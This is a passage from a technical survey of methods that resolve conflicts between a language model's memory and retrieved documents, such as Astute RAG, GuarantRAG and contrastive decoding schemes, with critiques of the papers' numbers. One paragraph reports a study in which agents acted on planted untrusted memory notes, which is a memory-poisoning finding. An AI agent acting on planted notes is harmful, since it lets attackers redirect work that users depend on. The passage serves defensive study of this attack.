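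With GPT-3.5 Turbo, BRIDGE scored 77.9% and plain RAG 53.7%. Most of BRIDGE's ability to refuse came from its fixed thresholds. When the researchers gave the model the same passages and scores but let it decide without the thresholds, accuracy on the questions it should have refused fell from 51% to 8%. The thresholds also led to unnecessary refusals. On another test, ConflictBank, where the supplied memory was always right, BRIDGE never gave a wrong answer but refused 24.7% of the questions. It averaged 5.9 model calls per question.

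Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness in prompted refusal. They let each prompt-based selector answer "I don't know", and scored one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one. With Llama 3.1 8B, evaluation of the context still answered 99.2% of questions, got more than half of them wrong, and averaged −7.6 points per 100 questions. The single prompt with a warning scored 25.4. SABER scored 43.9; it answered 65% of questions and got 16.2% of those wrong.

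Retrieved text can make models less likely to refuse. *IRB* found that models that recognised a question's false premise from memory often tried to answer the question once they had documents. Irrelevant documents did less harm than accurate ones on these questions, because the models discarded them and relied on memory.

### How good is the confidence?

Every selector depends on some estimate of whether an answer is right. Two common measures of that estimate, both used in *NOVA* (2026), a study of the confidence that models state in RAG, are expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. ECE sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

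$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidence scores give 0.5. A selector needs a good AUROC above all. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but its confidence is useless for choosing between answers.

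Huang and colleagues measured both across their three models and six question sets. The probability of the memory answer had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.87. For the context answer, it was between 0.42 and 0.64, often no better than chance. This explains why the threshold on the memory answer worked better than the one on the context answer for every model. It also means that the best of these rules barely assess the document. They estimate whether memory is right and follow the context whenever memory looks weak, even if the document is poor.

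A confident but outdated memory answer, such as Argentina as World Cup champion, passes the threshold and is used instead of a correct document. Even when no fact has changed, the rule keeps some wrong answers that the document would have corrected. On ClashEval questions with true documents, GPT-4o got 84.7% right with plain RAG and 61.6% with the threshold on its memory answer.

Poor retrieval can make a model's confidence even less reliable. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration error grew when none of the retrieved passages was helpful, which is when a selector most needs a reliable signal. With one helpful passage, models tended to be underconfident on most kinds of question.

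Trained estimates are better on familiar data but may not transfer to other data. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) feed three signals into the model as it generates, instead of explicitly choosing between answers: whether the document is on topic, whether its facts are consistent with the question, and whether the model could answer without it. They report that misleading documents overrode the model's memory 29.3 percentage points less often than with prompting. When Pham Van and Tran ran the method on GRACE with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 17.0, compared with 27.5 for an ordinary prompt.

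Pham Van and Tran point out that even a well-calibrated selector needs to know how often documents are right where it is used. If it learned from data in which a share $\pi_0$ of contexts was right, and the share is now $\pi$, the probability $P$ of a context answer should become $P'$, where

$$\log\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \log\frac{P}{1-P} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

Their selector was trained on data in which one context in four was right. If it gives a context answer a 50% chance of being right on that data, it should give the same answer 90% on data where three contexts in four are right. This correction is exact only if $P$ was calibrated on the training data and nothing else about the data has changed.

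The selector had been trained on database facts, but on ClashEval it had to judge passages of prose. With Llama, it gave an average confidence of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. It still beat an ordinary prompt by 11 points, but a method that ignored the documents and declined to answer 62% of the questions did better. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen's answers from memory were wrong 60% of the time, so few were worth selecting. The full system scored 2.0 on these questions, and an ordinary prompt scored 11.4.

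## Combining the two sources as text

A selector keeps one answer and discards the other, including anything correct in it. Astute RAG and GuarantRAG instead combine text from both sources. Astute RAG puts passages the model writes from memory beside the retrieved ones and has the model sort them before it answers. GuarantRAG has one model write a draft from memory and another write one from the documents, then steers the final answer towards the second draft, word by word.

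### How Astute RAG works

Wang and colleagues built Astute RAG entirely from prompts, so it needs no training and runs on closed models. For the question about the capital of France, a search might return three passages (invented here). Passage 1 gives Lyon as the capital, passage 2 mentions a session of parliament in the capital, Paris, and passage 3 is about Lyon's silk trade.

1. The model writes passages from memory that would help to answer the question, up to a limit, which is one by default. The prompt tells it to write "I don't know" if it is unsure. Here it writes passage 4, which gives Paris.
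2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as the model's own memory or external retrieval.
3. The model sorts the passages. It summarises those that agree, keeps conflicting ones in separate groups and drops the irrelevant ones. Passage 1 becomes the Lyon group, passages 2 and 4 become the Paris group, and passage 3 goes.
4. The model proposes an answer for each group and gives it a confidence score, perhaps 20% for Lyon and 95% for Paris.
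5. It compares the groups and answers Paris.

The last three steps fit into one prompt, so the default version calls the model twice. Each extra round of sorting adds a call. Accuracy rose with extra rounds, but by less each time.

The result in this example depends largely on Passage 2. If all three retrieved passages gave Lyon, the model would have to weigh three external passages against one of its own, and Astute RAG has no fixed rule for that. It only prompts the model for a score based on the "credibility and agreement" of the information. Agreement can also favor a wrong answer. On the World Cup question, an outdated memory passage and an article from 2023 would both name Argentina, giving that answer support from both memory and retrieval, while only the PBS News report would name Spain. The model can still answer correctly, but only if it takes the dates into account.

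In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model favored retrieved evidence over its own memory. When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, it wrote a passage naming Zachary Levi, while four retrieved passages named Jason Lee. It gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and answered Lee. The model could also choose not to write a passage. With a limit of one passage, it wrote an average of 0.69 per question, so it wrote none for about 31% of questions.

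### How well it does

The main test used 1,042 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and BioASQ, a biomedical set. Each question came with ten passages from Google Search, and roughly 70% of the passages lacked the right answer. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained a reference answer. All four models date from 2024.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral-Large | Mistral-Nemo |
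|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 54.5 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Plain RAG | 55.5 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 48.3 |
| GenRead | 53.6 | 54.7 | 52.7 | 48.7 |
| InstructRAG | 58.8 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 45.5 |
| Self-Route | 58.1 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| USC | 58.7 | 56.4 | 59.5 | 39.6 |
| Astute RAG | 61.7 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

GenRead adds self-written passages to the prompt without sorting anything. InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support its answer. Self-Route has the model choose between answering with and without the documents, much as a selector does. USC samples several answers and aggregates them, using about three times as many tokens as the other methods.

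Astute RAG leads the best alternative by 2.9 points on Claude, or about 30 questions. The paper's text gives the relative gain there as 6.85%, but the scores in its table give 4.9%. On the two Mistral models the lead is 0.4 and 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Merging the two sources therefore beat choosing between them (Self-Route) on the three larger models, but not on the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Wang and colleagues warn that the method needs a model that follows instructions and reasons well.

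Most of Astute RAG's six-point gain over plain RAG comes from conflicts, where exactly one of Claude's two answers was right. Astute RAG picked the right answer in about 80% of these cases, while plain RAG got just over half of them right. Conflicts make up about a fifth of the test, so they account for roughly five of the six points. Astute RAG also got some questions right where both answers were wrong, which a method that only chooses between the two answers cannot do.

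The worst case came from RGB, a benchmark that tests how well RAG handles noise. When Claude received five unhelpful passages per question, plain RAG scored more than 50 points below memory alone. Astute RAG came close to memory alone, while the other RAG methods stayed far behind. Astute RAG was also the only method to keep up with memory alone on the Google results when almost none of the passages contained the answer. These tests show that it can discard useless text. Five passages that agree on the same false answer would be a harder test, because step 3 would put them in one large, consistent group.

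Several partial versions, all run on Gemini, show which steps matter.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 53.7 |
| Filter irrelevant retrieved passages | 54.8 |
| Add memory passages, then filter both kinds | 57.9 |
| Full sorting, without source labels | 58.6 |
| Astute RAG | 59.2 |

Adding what the model remembers and removing irrelevant text gives 4.2 of the 5.5 points. Grouping and labelling supply the remaining 1.3.

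### Do models favour text they wrote themselves?

When a prompt includes a passage the model wrote itself, the model may prefer that passage for the wrong reasons. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. Each question came with two passages of about the same length in random order, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by the model. The test used only questions where one passage led to the right answer and the other to a wrong one.

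GPT-4 answered 91.3% of the Natural Questions items correctly when only the passage it had generated was right, but 17.7% when only the retrieved passage was right. It had answered all of the questions in the second group correctly when given the retrieved passage alone. GPT-3.5 scored 91.9% and 14.9%, respectively.

One question was which city was the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was under construction. GPT-3.5's own passage began with the claim that the capital was Karachi. The retrieved passage contained the right answer, Rawalpindi, where the capital had first moved temporarily, but GPT-3.5 answered Karachi.

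The evidence suggests that a model does not favor its own passages because they match the answer it would give from memory. Its direct answer sometimes differs from the answer in a passage it writes, and PAIRS uses this disagreement to trigger a search. On questions where GPT-3.5's direct answer matched neither the self-written passage nor the retrieved one, it still gave the self-written passage's answer 67.8% of the time, the retrieved passage's 12.9%, and its own direct answer only 0.9%. It also preferred passages by Llama 2 13B to retrieved ones by nearly the same margin.

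The paper identifies two properties of the text that matter more. A self-written passage is closer to the question's wording, often repeating it and then stating the answer, and the preference grew with that difference in similarity. It is also complete, whereas retrieval systems cut articles into chunks of fixed length. The researchers measured the preference as

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{gen}} - \rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}} + \rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

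where $\rho_{\text{gen}}$ and $\rho_{\text{ret}}$ are the shares of answers that match the generated and the retrieved passage. When they had the models write longer passages and cut those short as well, the measure fell from 0.75 to 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.26 for Llama 2 13B. Cutting in mid-sentence instead of at a full stop made little further difference, so the missing content mattered more than the broken sentences.

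*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this study. It found little preference for self-written text in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, but most of its machine-written passages were paraphrases of human ones, so they weren't especially close to the question. When the models wrote passages directly from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 favoured those passages 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on a second set. Llama 2 showed no such preference, choosing them 38% and 57% of the time. The two studies are consistent if some models favour any text that answers the question plainly, whoever wrote it.

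That is a problem for Astute RAG, whose first step has the model write this kind of passage. The GenRead row of its results may show the effect, since adding unsorted self-written passages lowered Claude's score by 1.9 points, although it raised Gemini's by 1.0. Astute RAG has two defences against this. The model may decline to write a passage, and step 3 rewrites all the passages as short summaries, which should remove much of the advantage of a fluent, complete text. Nobody has directly measured how much the summaries help.

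### Do source labels cure it?

Labels are the more visible defence, but there is little evidence that they help in question answering. Removing them from Astute RAG lowered Gemini's overall score by 0.6 points, or about six questions out of 1,042. Labels raised the score by 2.1 points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA. A survey, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), concludes from this comparison that it remains unclear when a model can use the labels to identify an authoritative passage. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* did not test labels.

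Models do respond to other kinds of labels. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and products. They compared the probability of each answer with and without an invented source attached to each table. Every model favoured a table with a named source over one without. In the ranking across all 13 models, government agencies came first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference for the more credible one. A search that returns several copies of one false article could mislead Astute RAG in the same way.

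The newest evidence comes from agents, which keep notes between tasks and may pick up planted ones. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) labelled such notes as trusted or untrusted and tested six models. When both kinds were in view, the models chose the trusted note in all 990 cases. When only an untrusted note was available, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini never acted on it (0 of 566 cases), but GPT-6.1 Terra did in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349.

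Current models can therefore follow a label that tells them what to trust. The labels "own memory" and "external retrieval" only record where a passage came from, and each source is right in about half of the conflicts, so the model still has to judge the content. A more informative label might give the website and date of a retrieved passage and the date when the model's training text ends. Some of the remaining failures in *Ask, Forget, Repair* arose because an earlier merging step had already destroyed the trusted note. Astute RAG also merges passages, and a poor summary could lose the detail that settles a conflict, such as the year of a final.

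### How GuarantRAG works

Unlike Astute RAG, which tries to determine what is true, GuarantRAG (Zhao et al., ACL, July 2026) mostly assumes the documents are accurate and focuses on writing a good answer from them. It starts from an experiment with GPT-4o in which the researchers increased the documents' influence on the answer in steps. Factual accuracy, which an automatic checker judged against the documents, rose from 67.1% to 81.5%, but coherence fell from 92.3% to 66.3%. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary RAG inserts bracketed figures from a document into sentences that would read better without them.

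GuarantRAG therefore assigns coherence to one draft and facts to another.

1. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters decides whether the question needs documents. If not, the main model answers from memory.
2. Otherwise the main model writes a memory draft, which the paper calls the Inner-Answer. Its purpose is to supply the structure and reasoning of the final answer, and its facts may be wrong.
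3. A separately trained copy of the model, the evidence model, reads the question and the documents and writes an evidence draft, or Refer-Answer.
4. An auxiliary model splits the evidence draft into segments that are meant to contain one fact each.
5. The main model writes the final answer, and at each token the system nudges it towards the segment that best matches the sentence in progress.

Zhao and colleagues train the evidence model in step 3 with direct preference optimisation. The loss has the same form as in CR-DPO, but the preferred text is the content of the retrieved documents and the rejected text is the model's own memory draft. The loss falls as the evidence model makes the documents' text more likely, and the memory draft less likely, than the original model did.

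Since the preferred text is the document itself, the easiest way to lower this loss is to copy the document out. Two penalties discourage that:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; |y_{\text{ref}}| - |y_{\text{inner}}|\bigr)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \cos\bigl(E(q),\, E(y_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

The first is zero unless the evidence draft, $y_{\text{ref}}$, is longer than the memory draft, $y_{\text{inner}}$, and then it grows with the square of the excess length. The second compares vectors for the question and the evidence draft, and shrinks as the draft gets closer to the topic. It doesn't measure whether the draft is true, since a draft that names Lyon as the capital of France is as on topic as one that names Paris. The paper doesn't explain how it trains a model on the length of its own output, which is a count and has no gradient.

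### Steering the final answer

In step 5, the system turns the sentence in progress and every evidence segment into vectors and picks the segment $s^*$ with the closest match. It then adds that segment's vector to the model's hidden state $h_t$, the vector from which the model computes its scores for the next token:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \gamma\, h(s^*)$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how hard the evidence pulls. Since the scores are the hidden state times a fixed matrix, $W$, the addition raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount for as long as $s^*$ stays the same:

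$$W\tilde{h}_t = W h_t + \gamma\, W h(s^*)$$

Suppose the memory path puts the log-odds of Lyon over Paris at −4.5, as in the earlier example, and the evidence draft includes a segment with the claim that Lyon is the capital. If the added term favours Lyon by 5 (an invented number), the log-odds become 0.5, and the model will probably write Lyon. If it favours Lyon by 3, they become −1.5, and the model will probably write Paris. The outcome depends on the size of the added term and the log-odds from the memory path, and nothing in the formula represents whether the segment is true.

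The formula also adds the best-matching segment at every step, even if that match is poor. An appendix gives a relevance threshold of 0.68, also written $\gamma$, so there may be a cut-off that the main formula omits.

Steering did better than merging the two drafts in a prompt. When Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to combine the best of both drafts, it averaged 67.6 on three question sets, compared with 71.7 for steering. Their prompt included no grouping or source labels, so the comparison doesn't show how Astute RAG would have done.

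### What GuarantRAG achieves

The main test used five datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Wizard of Wikipedia (conversations) and ELI5 (questions that need long explanations). Each score averages five measures of similarity to a reference answer, from exact match to comparisons of meaning, so it isn't a percentage of right answers. Each cell below gives this score, followed by the hallucination rate.

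| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 54.8 / 38.2% | 57.3 / 35.8% | 59.5 / 32.9% |
| Standard RAG | 60.0 / 32.6% | 62.8 / 30.4% | 64.0 / 34.7% |
| P-RAG | 69.0 / 22.9% | 72.5 / 20.4% | 73.8 / 25.6% |
| GuarantRAG | 74.0 / 15.7% | 75.8 / 13.2% | 76.7 / 18.4% |

P-RAG, the strongest competing method, stores documents in added weights instead of placing them in the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, GuarantRAG cut the hallucination rate to 15.7%, from 32.6% with standard RAG. Human raters scored the structure of its answers 4.68 out of 5, compared with 4.72 for answers from memory and 4.15 for standard RAG. These results support taking structure from one draft and facts from another.

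The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The 8B average is given as 74.0, but the five scores it summarises (76.4, 69.8, 75.1, 68.9 and 74.6) have a mean of 73.0. Averaging the appendix's breakdown of those scores by measure gives about 72.0, and on that basis the lead over P-RAG is 3.4 points, not 5.0. For the 14B model with reasoning on, the hallucination rate falls from 34.7% to 18.4% in one table and from 31.4% to 21.8% in another that uses the same search method. The paper also reports p-values below 0.002 from ten bootstrap resamples, which are too few to support values that small. GuarantRAG leads in every table, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

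The ablation removes one component at a time from the 14B version, whose average in this table is 74.2.

| Version | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GuarantRAG | 74.2 | |
| Without preference training | 70.5 | −3.7 |
| Without relevance penalty | 69.1 | −5.1 |
| Without steering by segments | 68.9 | −5.3 |
| Without length penalty | 66.8 | −7.4 |
| Standard RAG | 62.1 | −12.1 |

Removing the length penalty lowers performance twice as much as removing the preference training. Preference training without a limit on length therefore seems to be worse than no preference training, presumably because the evidence draft becomes a copy of the documents. In a separate test on HotpotQA, steering alone raised exact match from 34.5 to 37.1, preference training alone to 38.2, and both together to 40.7, so their effects roughly add up.

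The gate in step 1 hardly seems to matter. Replacing it with a random choice that sent half the questions to retrieval lowered the score only from 76.7 to 75.9. This small drop is hard to reconcile with the main results. If the half answered from memory scored 59.5, the average for memory alone, the half with retrieval would have to average 92.3 to reach 75.9. GuarantRAG's best score on any set with these Qwen3 models was 80.3.

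### When the documents are wrong

The preference training always favours the answer based on the documents. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the memory draft is sometimes correct, and that the training then pushes the evidence model away from a right answer. They defend this on the grounds that the evidence model never writes the final answer. The main model writes it, and its weights are unchanged, so they still encode that the capital is Paris. But the steering step pulls the main model's answer towards the evidence draft, and no step checks which of the two drafts is right.

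The hallucination rate can't reveal this problem. Three annotators counted a claim as hallucinated if the documents contradicted it or didn't contain it. If the document gives Lyon, Paris counts as a hallucination and Lyon doesn't. True details from memory also count as hallucinations when the documents don't mention them, which partly explains why answers from memory alone have the highest rate for two of the three models.

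Neither the main tests nor the appendix includes deliberately false documents. The closest is a noise test that added up to five irrelevant documents to five relevant ones, in which GuarantRAG kept 90.3% of its original score. Irrelevant documents are easier to handle than false ones because their segments match the sentence in progress poorly, so the system will tend not to select them. A false document about the capital of France, for example, would match a sentence on that subject very well. Human judges also checked 300 memory drafts, for form only, and considered 89.4% of them structurally valid.

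One of the paper's examples shows the risk. The question is how the 2023 earthquakes affected Turkey's economic growth, and the retrieved document puts growth that year at 2.8%. GuarantRAG works this figure into a fluent paragraph, and the paper presents this as a success, but Turkey's official statistics initially put 2023 growth at 4.5%.

GuarantRAG is therefore meant for questions where the retrieved evidence corrects the model's memory or where memory has nothing to add. It suits a company's own manuals or a checked medical library better than an open web search. Zhao and colleagues list its assumption that retrieval is high-quality as one of its limitations.

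### What the two designs cost

| | Astute RAG | GuarantRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a full-size model | 2 | 3 |
| Calls to a smaller model | none | 2 |
| Extra tokens over plain RAG | under 5% | 16% |
| Training | none | gate and evidence model |
| Access needed | prompts only | hidden states |

The counts are for a question that needs documents, with Astute RAG at its default settings. GuarantRAG's three full-size calls produce the memory draft, the evidence draft and the final answer. Its smaller models run the gate and split the evidence draft. Zhao and colleagues measured 4.23 seconds per question for GuarantRAG, a third more than the 3.18 seconds for standard RAG.

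GuarantRAG's 16% looks low for three drafts. Standard RAG used about 2,000 tokens per question in that test, nearly all of them for reasoning, so two more full rounds would have tripled the total. The gate may explain part of the difference, since in another test it sent 57% of questions straight to the model's own memory. Token counts also don't measure hardware memory, which roughly doubles because the evidence model has to stay loaded beside the main one.

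Closed models don't expose their hidden states, so Zhao and colleagues turned each nudge into a temporary instruction in the prompt, sampled several continuations, and had a small local model choose the best match. On DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this version scored 4.6 to 4.8 points higher than standard RAG, compared with a gain of about 13 points on the Qwen3 models. Approximating the nudges with text probably accounts for part of the difference, but the closed models also started from higher scores, so they had less room to improve.

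## Mixing the two sets of next-token probabilities

A system can also combine memory and context before either has produced a full answer. For every token, it runs the model once with the retrieved document in the prompt and once without, merges the two probability distributions, and picks the next token from the result. It adds that token to both prompts and repeats. Once the answer has begun, the memory path is no longer fully independent, because if the system writes "Lyon", the run without the document has to continue from "Lyon" too. GuarantRAG also adjusts generation at each token, but it uses vectors from a finished draft.

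The calculations in this section use one invented example. From memory, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Lyon 0.1. With a document that names Lyon as the capital of France, it gives Paris 0.3 and Lyon 0.7.

### The weighted average in kNN-LM

The simplest way to merge two distributions is to average them. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, did this with kNN-LM, a year before RAG got its name. Their system stores an entry for every token in a text collection. The entry pairs a vector representing the preceding text with the token that came next. At each step, the system finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one and turns their tokens into a distribution, $p_{\text{kNN}}$, in which closer matches count for more. It then mixes this with the model's own distribution:

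$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

The model runs only once per token, since the second distribution comes from the lookup. On a Wikipedia test set, mixing the two distributions lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training, using the model's own training text as the collection. A model trained on 100 million tokens that could look up text from a collection of 3 billion had lower perplexity than one trained on all 3 billion (13.73 against 15.17).

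The best weight for the retrieved probabilities depended on how similar the text was to the model's training data. It was 0.25 when the collection was the training text, and 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted books.

In the example, equal weights give Paris a probability of (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, and the answer changes to Lyon once the context has more than two thirds of the weight. A token also stays fairly likely in an average if either source gives it a high probability. If memory gives a new champion's name a probability of one in a million and the document gives it 0.6, the equal average is still about 0.3.

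### The power family

Later methods mostly multiply the distributions instead of adding them. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (June 2026) puts them into one formula with a single dial, $\tau$:

$$q_\tau(y) \propto p_{\text{memory}}(y)^{1-\tau}\; p_{\text{context}}(y)^{\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the model answers from memory, and at $\tau = 1$ it does ordinary RAG. Values in between interpolate between the two, and a token needs some support from both sources to score well. Above 1 the exponent on memory is negative, so the formula divides by the memory probability and penalises tokens the model would favour from memory alone. The paper calls this extrapolation.

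The effect on two competing answers is easy to work out. Write $\ell_m$ for the log-odds of Lyon over Paris from memory and $\ell_c$ for the log-odds with the document. In the ratio $q_\tau(\text{Lyon})/q_\tau(\text{Paris})$, the normalising constant cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

$$\ell(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,\ell_m + \tau\,\ell_c = \ell_m + \tau(\ell_c - \ell_m)$$

This is a straight line in $\tau$. It crosses zero, and the preferred answer reverses, at

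$$\tau^* = \frac{-\ell_m}{\ell_c - \ell_m}$$

In the example, $\ell_m = \ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.20$ and $\ell_c = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, so $\tau^* = 2.20/3.04 = 0.72$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the log-odds are −0.67 and Paris has a probability of 66%. At $\tau = 2$ they are 3.89 and Paris has 2%, far below the 30% that the model gives it after reading the document.

Whenever memory and context prefer different answers, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_c$ have opposite signs and the reversal point lies between 0 and 1. The line does not depend on which answer is true, so a large $\tau$ gives the document's answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

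The two ranges also have different justifications. The paper proves that interpolation gives the distribution closest to memory among those within a fixed distance of the context distribution. Extrapolation is the best compromise between staying close to the context distribution and moving away from memory, but moving away from memory makes sense only for someone who already believes that memory is the problem.

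### Four older methods on the dial

Context-aware decoding (CAD), the method in *Trusting Your Evidence*, uses a fixed strength $\alpha$, which corresponds to $\tau = 1 + \alpha$. The paper sets $\alpha$ to 1 for knowledge-conflict tasks and 0.5 for summarization.

AdaCAD, from Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a measure of how much the two distributions differ at that step, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $m$ is the average of distributions $p$ and $q$, then

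$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} + \tfrac12 \sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, so AdaCAD's $\tau$ lies between 1 and 2. AdaCAD therefore shifts the probabilities less when the model's memory and the document agree, but always toward the document.

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents COIECD, which sorts the candidate tokens at each step into conflicting and non-conflicting ones. Conflicting tokens get $\tau = 1 + \alpha$, and non-conflicting tokens get $\tau = \alpha$. Yuan and colleagues want memory to have more influence on the non-conflicting tokens, but they set $\alpha = 1$, which gives those tokens $\tau = 1$, the same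 as ordinary RAG.

COIECD's test for conflict compares how surprising a token is, given the document, with the entropy of the memory distribution. A softmax then normalises the difference. But the entropy is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it, and the memory distribution no longer affects the test. With the published threshold of 0.25, the test on the likely tokens reduces to checking whether the second most likely token has more than a quarter of the probability of the most likely one when the document is in the prompt. COIECD therefore pushes the output towards the document when the model's prediction is uncertain with the document in the prompt, regardless of what it would predict from memory.

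CoCoA, from Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, is harder to place. The published formula is an interpolation with $\tau = \lambda$, which simplifies to

$$\lambda = \frac{m^5}{m^5 + e^{D + \Delta H}}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the two most likely tokens given the document, $D$ is the Rényi divergence, and $\Delta H$ is the drop in entropy that the document causes. The paper's text describes $\lambda$ as rising with conflict, but in the formula it falls. According to *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, the public code instead fixes $\lambda$ at 0.5 and adds 1, so $\tau$ is always 1.5.

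| Method | $\tau$ | $\tau$ in the example | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| CoCoA, published formula | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| Ordinary RAG | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| AdaCAD | 1 to 2 | 1.30 | 15% |
| CoCoA, public code | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9% |
| COIECD, $\alpha = 1$ | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2% |
| CAD, $\alpha = 1$ | 2 | 2 | 2% |

Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA raised Llama 3 8B from 47.8% to 79.2% on NQ-Swap, a test that counts the document's answer as correct even when it contradicts the model's memory. Interpolation makes that answer less likely than ordinary RAG does, so the scores probably came from something like the code rather than the formula.

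### Adaptive regime routing

All the older methods, at least as implemented, keep $\tau$ at or above 1. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* proposes adaptive regime routing (ARR), in which $\tau$ can also go below 1. ARR takes two steps at each token.

1. The gate compares the highest probability in the context distribution with the highest in the memory distribution.
2. The strength $s$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in AdaCAD. If the context's top probability is higher, $\tau = 1 + s$. Otherwise $\tau = 1 - s$.

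In the example, memory's top probability (0.9 for Paris) is higher than the context's (0.7 for Lyon). The divergence is 0.30, so $\tau = 0.70$, just under the reversal point of 0.72, and Paris ranks first with 51%. AdaCAD computes the same 0.30 but adds it, which leaves Paris with 15%. ConfCD, a 2024 baseline in Wang and colleagues' tests of AdaCAD, had already compared the two top probabilities, but it used the result only to decide how strongly to favour the document.

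The weakness is that the gate uses confidence as a measure of reliability. Suppose a more strongly worded document raises the probability of Lyon to 0.95. The context's top probability is now higher than memory's, the divergence is 0.62 and $\tau$ becomes 1.62. Paris falls to 0.2%, compared with 5% in ordinary RAG, so ARR makes the error worse when a document is persuasive but false. The gate also switches abruptly. When Lyon rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the gate stops favouring memory and Paris drops from 53%, where it is the most likely token, to 0.8%.

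Documents often do make models this confident, which is also why comparing the raw probabilities of two finished answers favours the document.

The gate can also fail in the other direction. Suppose an outdated model gives Argentina a probability of 0.95 as World Cup champion, but gives Spain 0.8 when shown a correct report. Ordinary RAG answers Spain. ARR sets $\tau$ to 0.52 because the prediction from memory is more confident, and gives Argentina 0.67.

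### What TriState-Bench measures

To test both directions, the researchers built TriState-Bench, which sorts questions by what each model can answer from memory. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. Each fact comes with a question phrased three ways, a passage containing the right answer, and a passage containing a wrong answer of the same type.

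Each model first answers all three phrasings without a passage, once by taking the most probable token at every step and then several times by random sampling. A fact counts as known if the model reliably gets all three right, and the model's memory counts as wrong if it reliably misses all three. The benchmark keeps only these clear-cut cases. Pairing the facts with passages then gives 400 questions each for correction, resistance and agreement. The benchmark leaves out cases where memory and context are both wrong, since no value of $\tau$ could be expected to help.

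Some of the false passages contain clues. One makes John Adams the first president of the United States but keeps George Washington's dates in office, 1789 to 1797.

The table shows exact match averaged over four base models (ones without assistant training): Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

| Method | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.5 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
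| Ordinary RAG | 81.7 | 3.1 | 81.8 |
| CAD | 46.0 | 0.4 | 38.8 |
| COIECD | 65.3 | 1.1 | 62.1 |
| AdaCAD | 77.3 | 2.0 | 76.8 |
| CoCoA | 48.4 | 0.8 | 44.6 |
| ARR | 83.3 | 22.1 | 85.2 |

On resistance, none of the four older methods scored above 3.3 on any model. ARR scored between 15.8 (Qwen) and 33.3 (Llama 3). That is a large improvement on ordinary RAG, whose best score was 5.3, but the models could answer all of these questions from memory, and ARR still failed on at least two thirds of them. The confident false document in the example is presumably typical.

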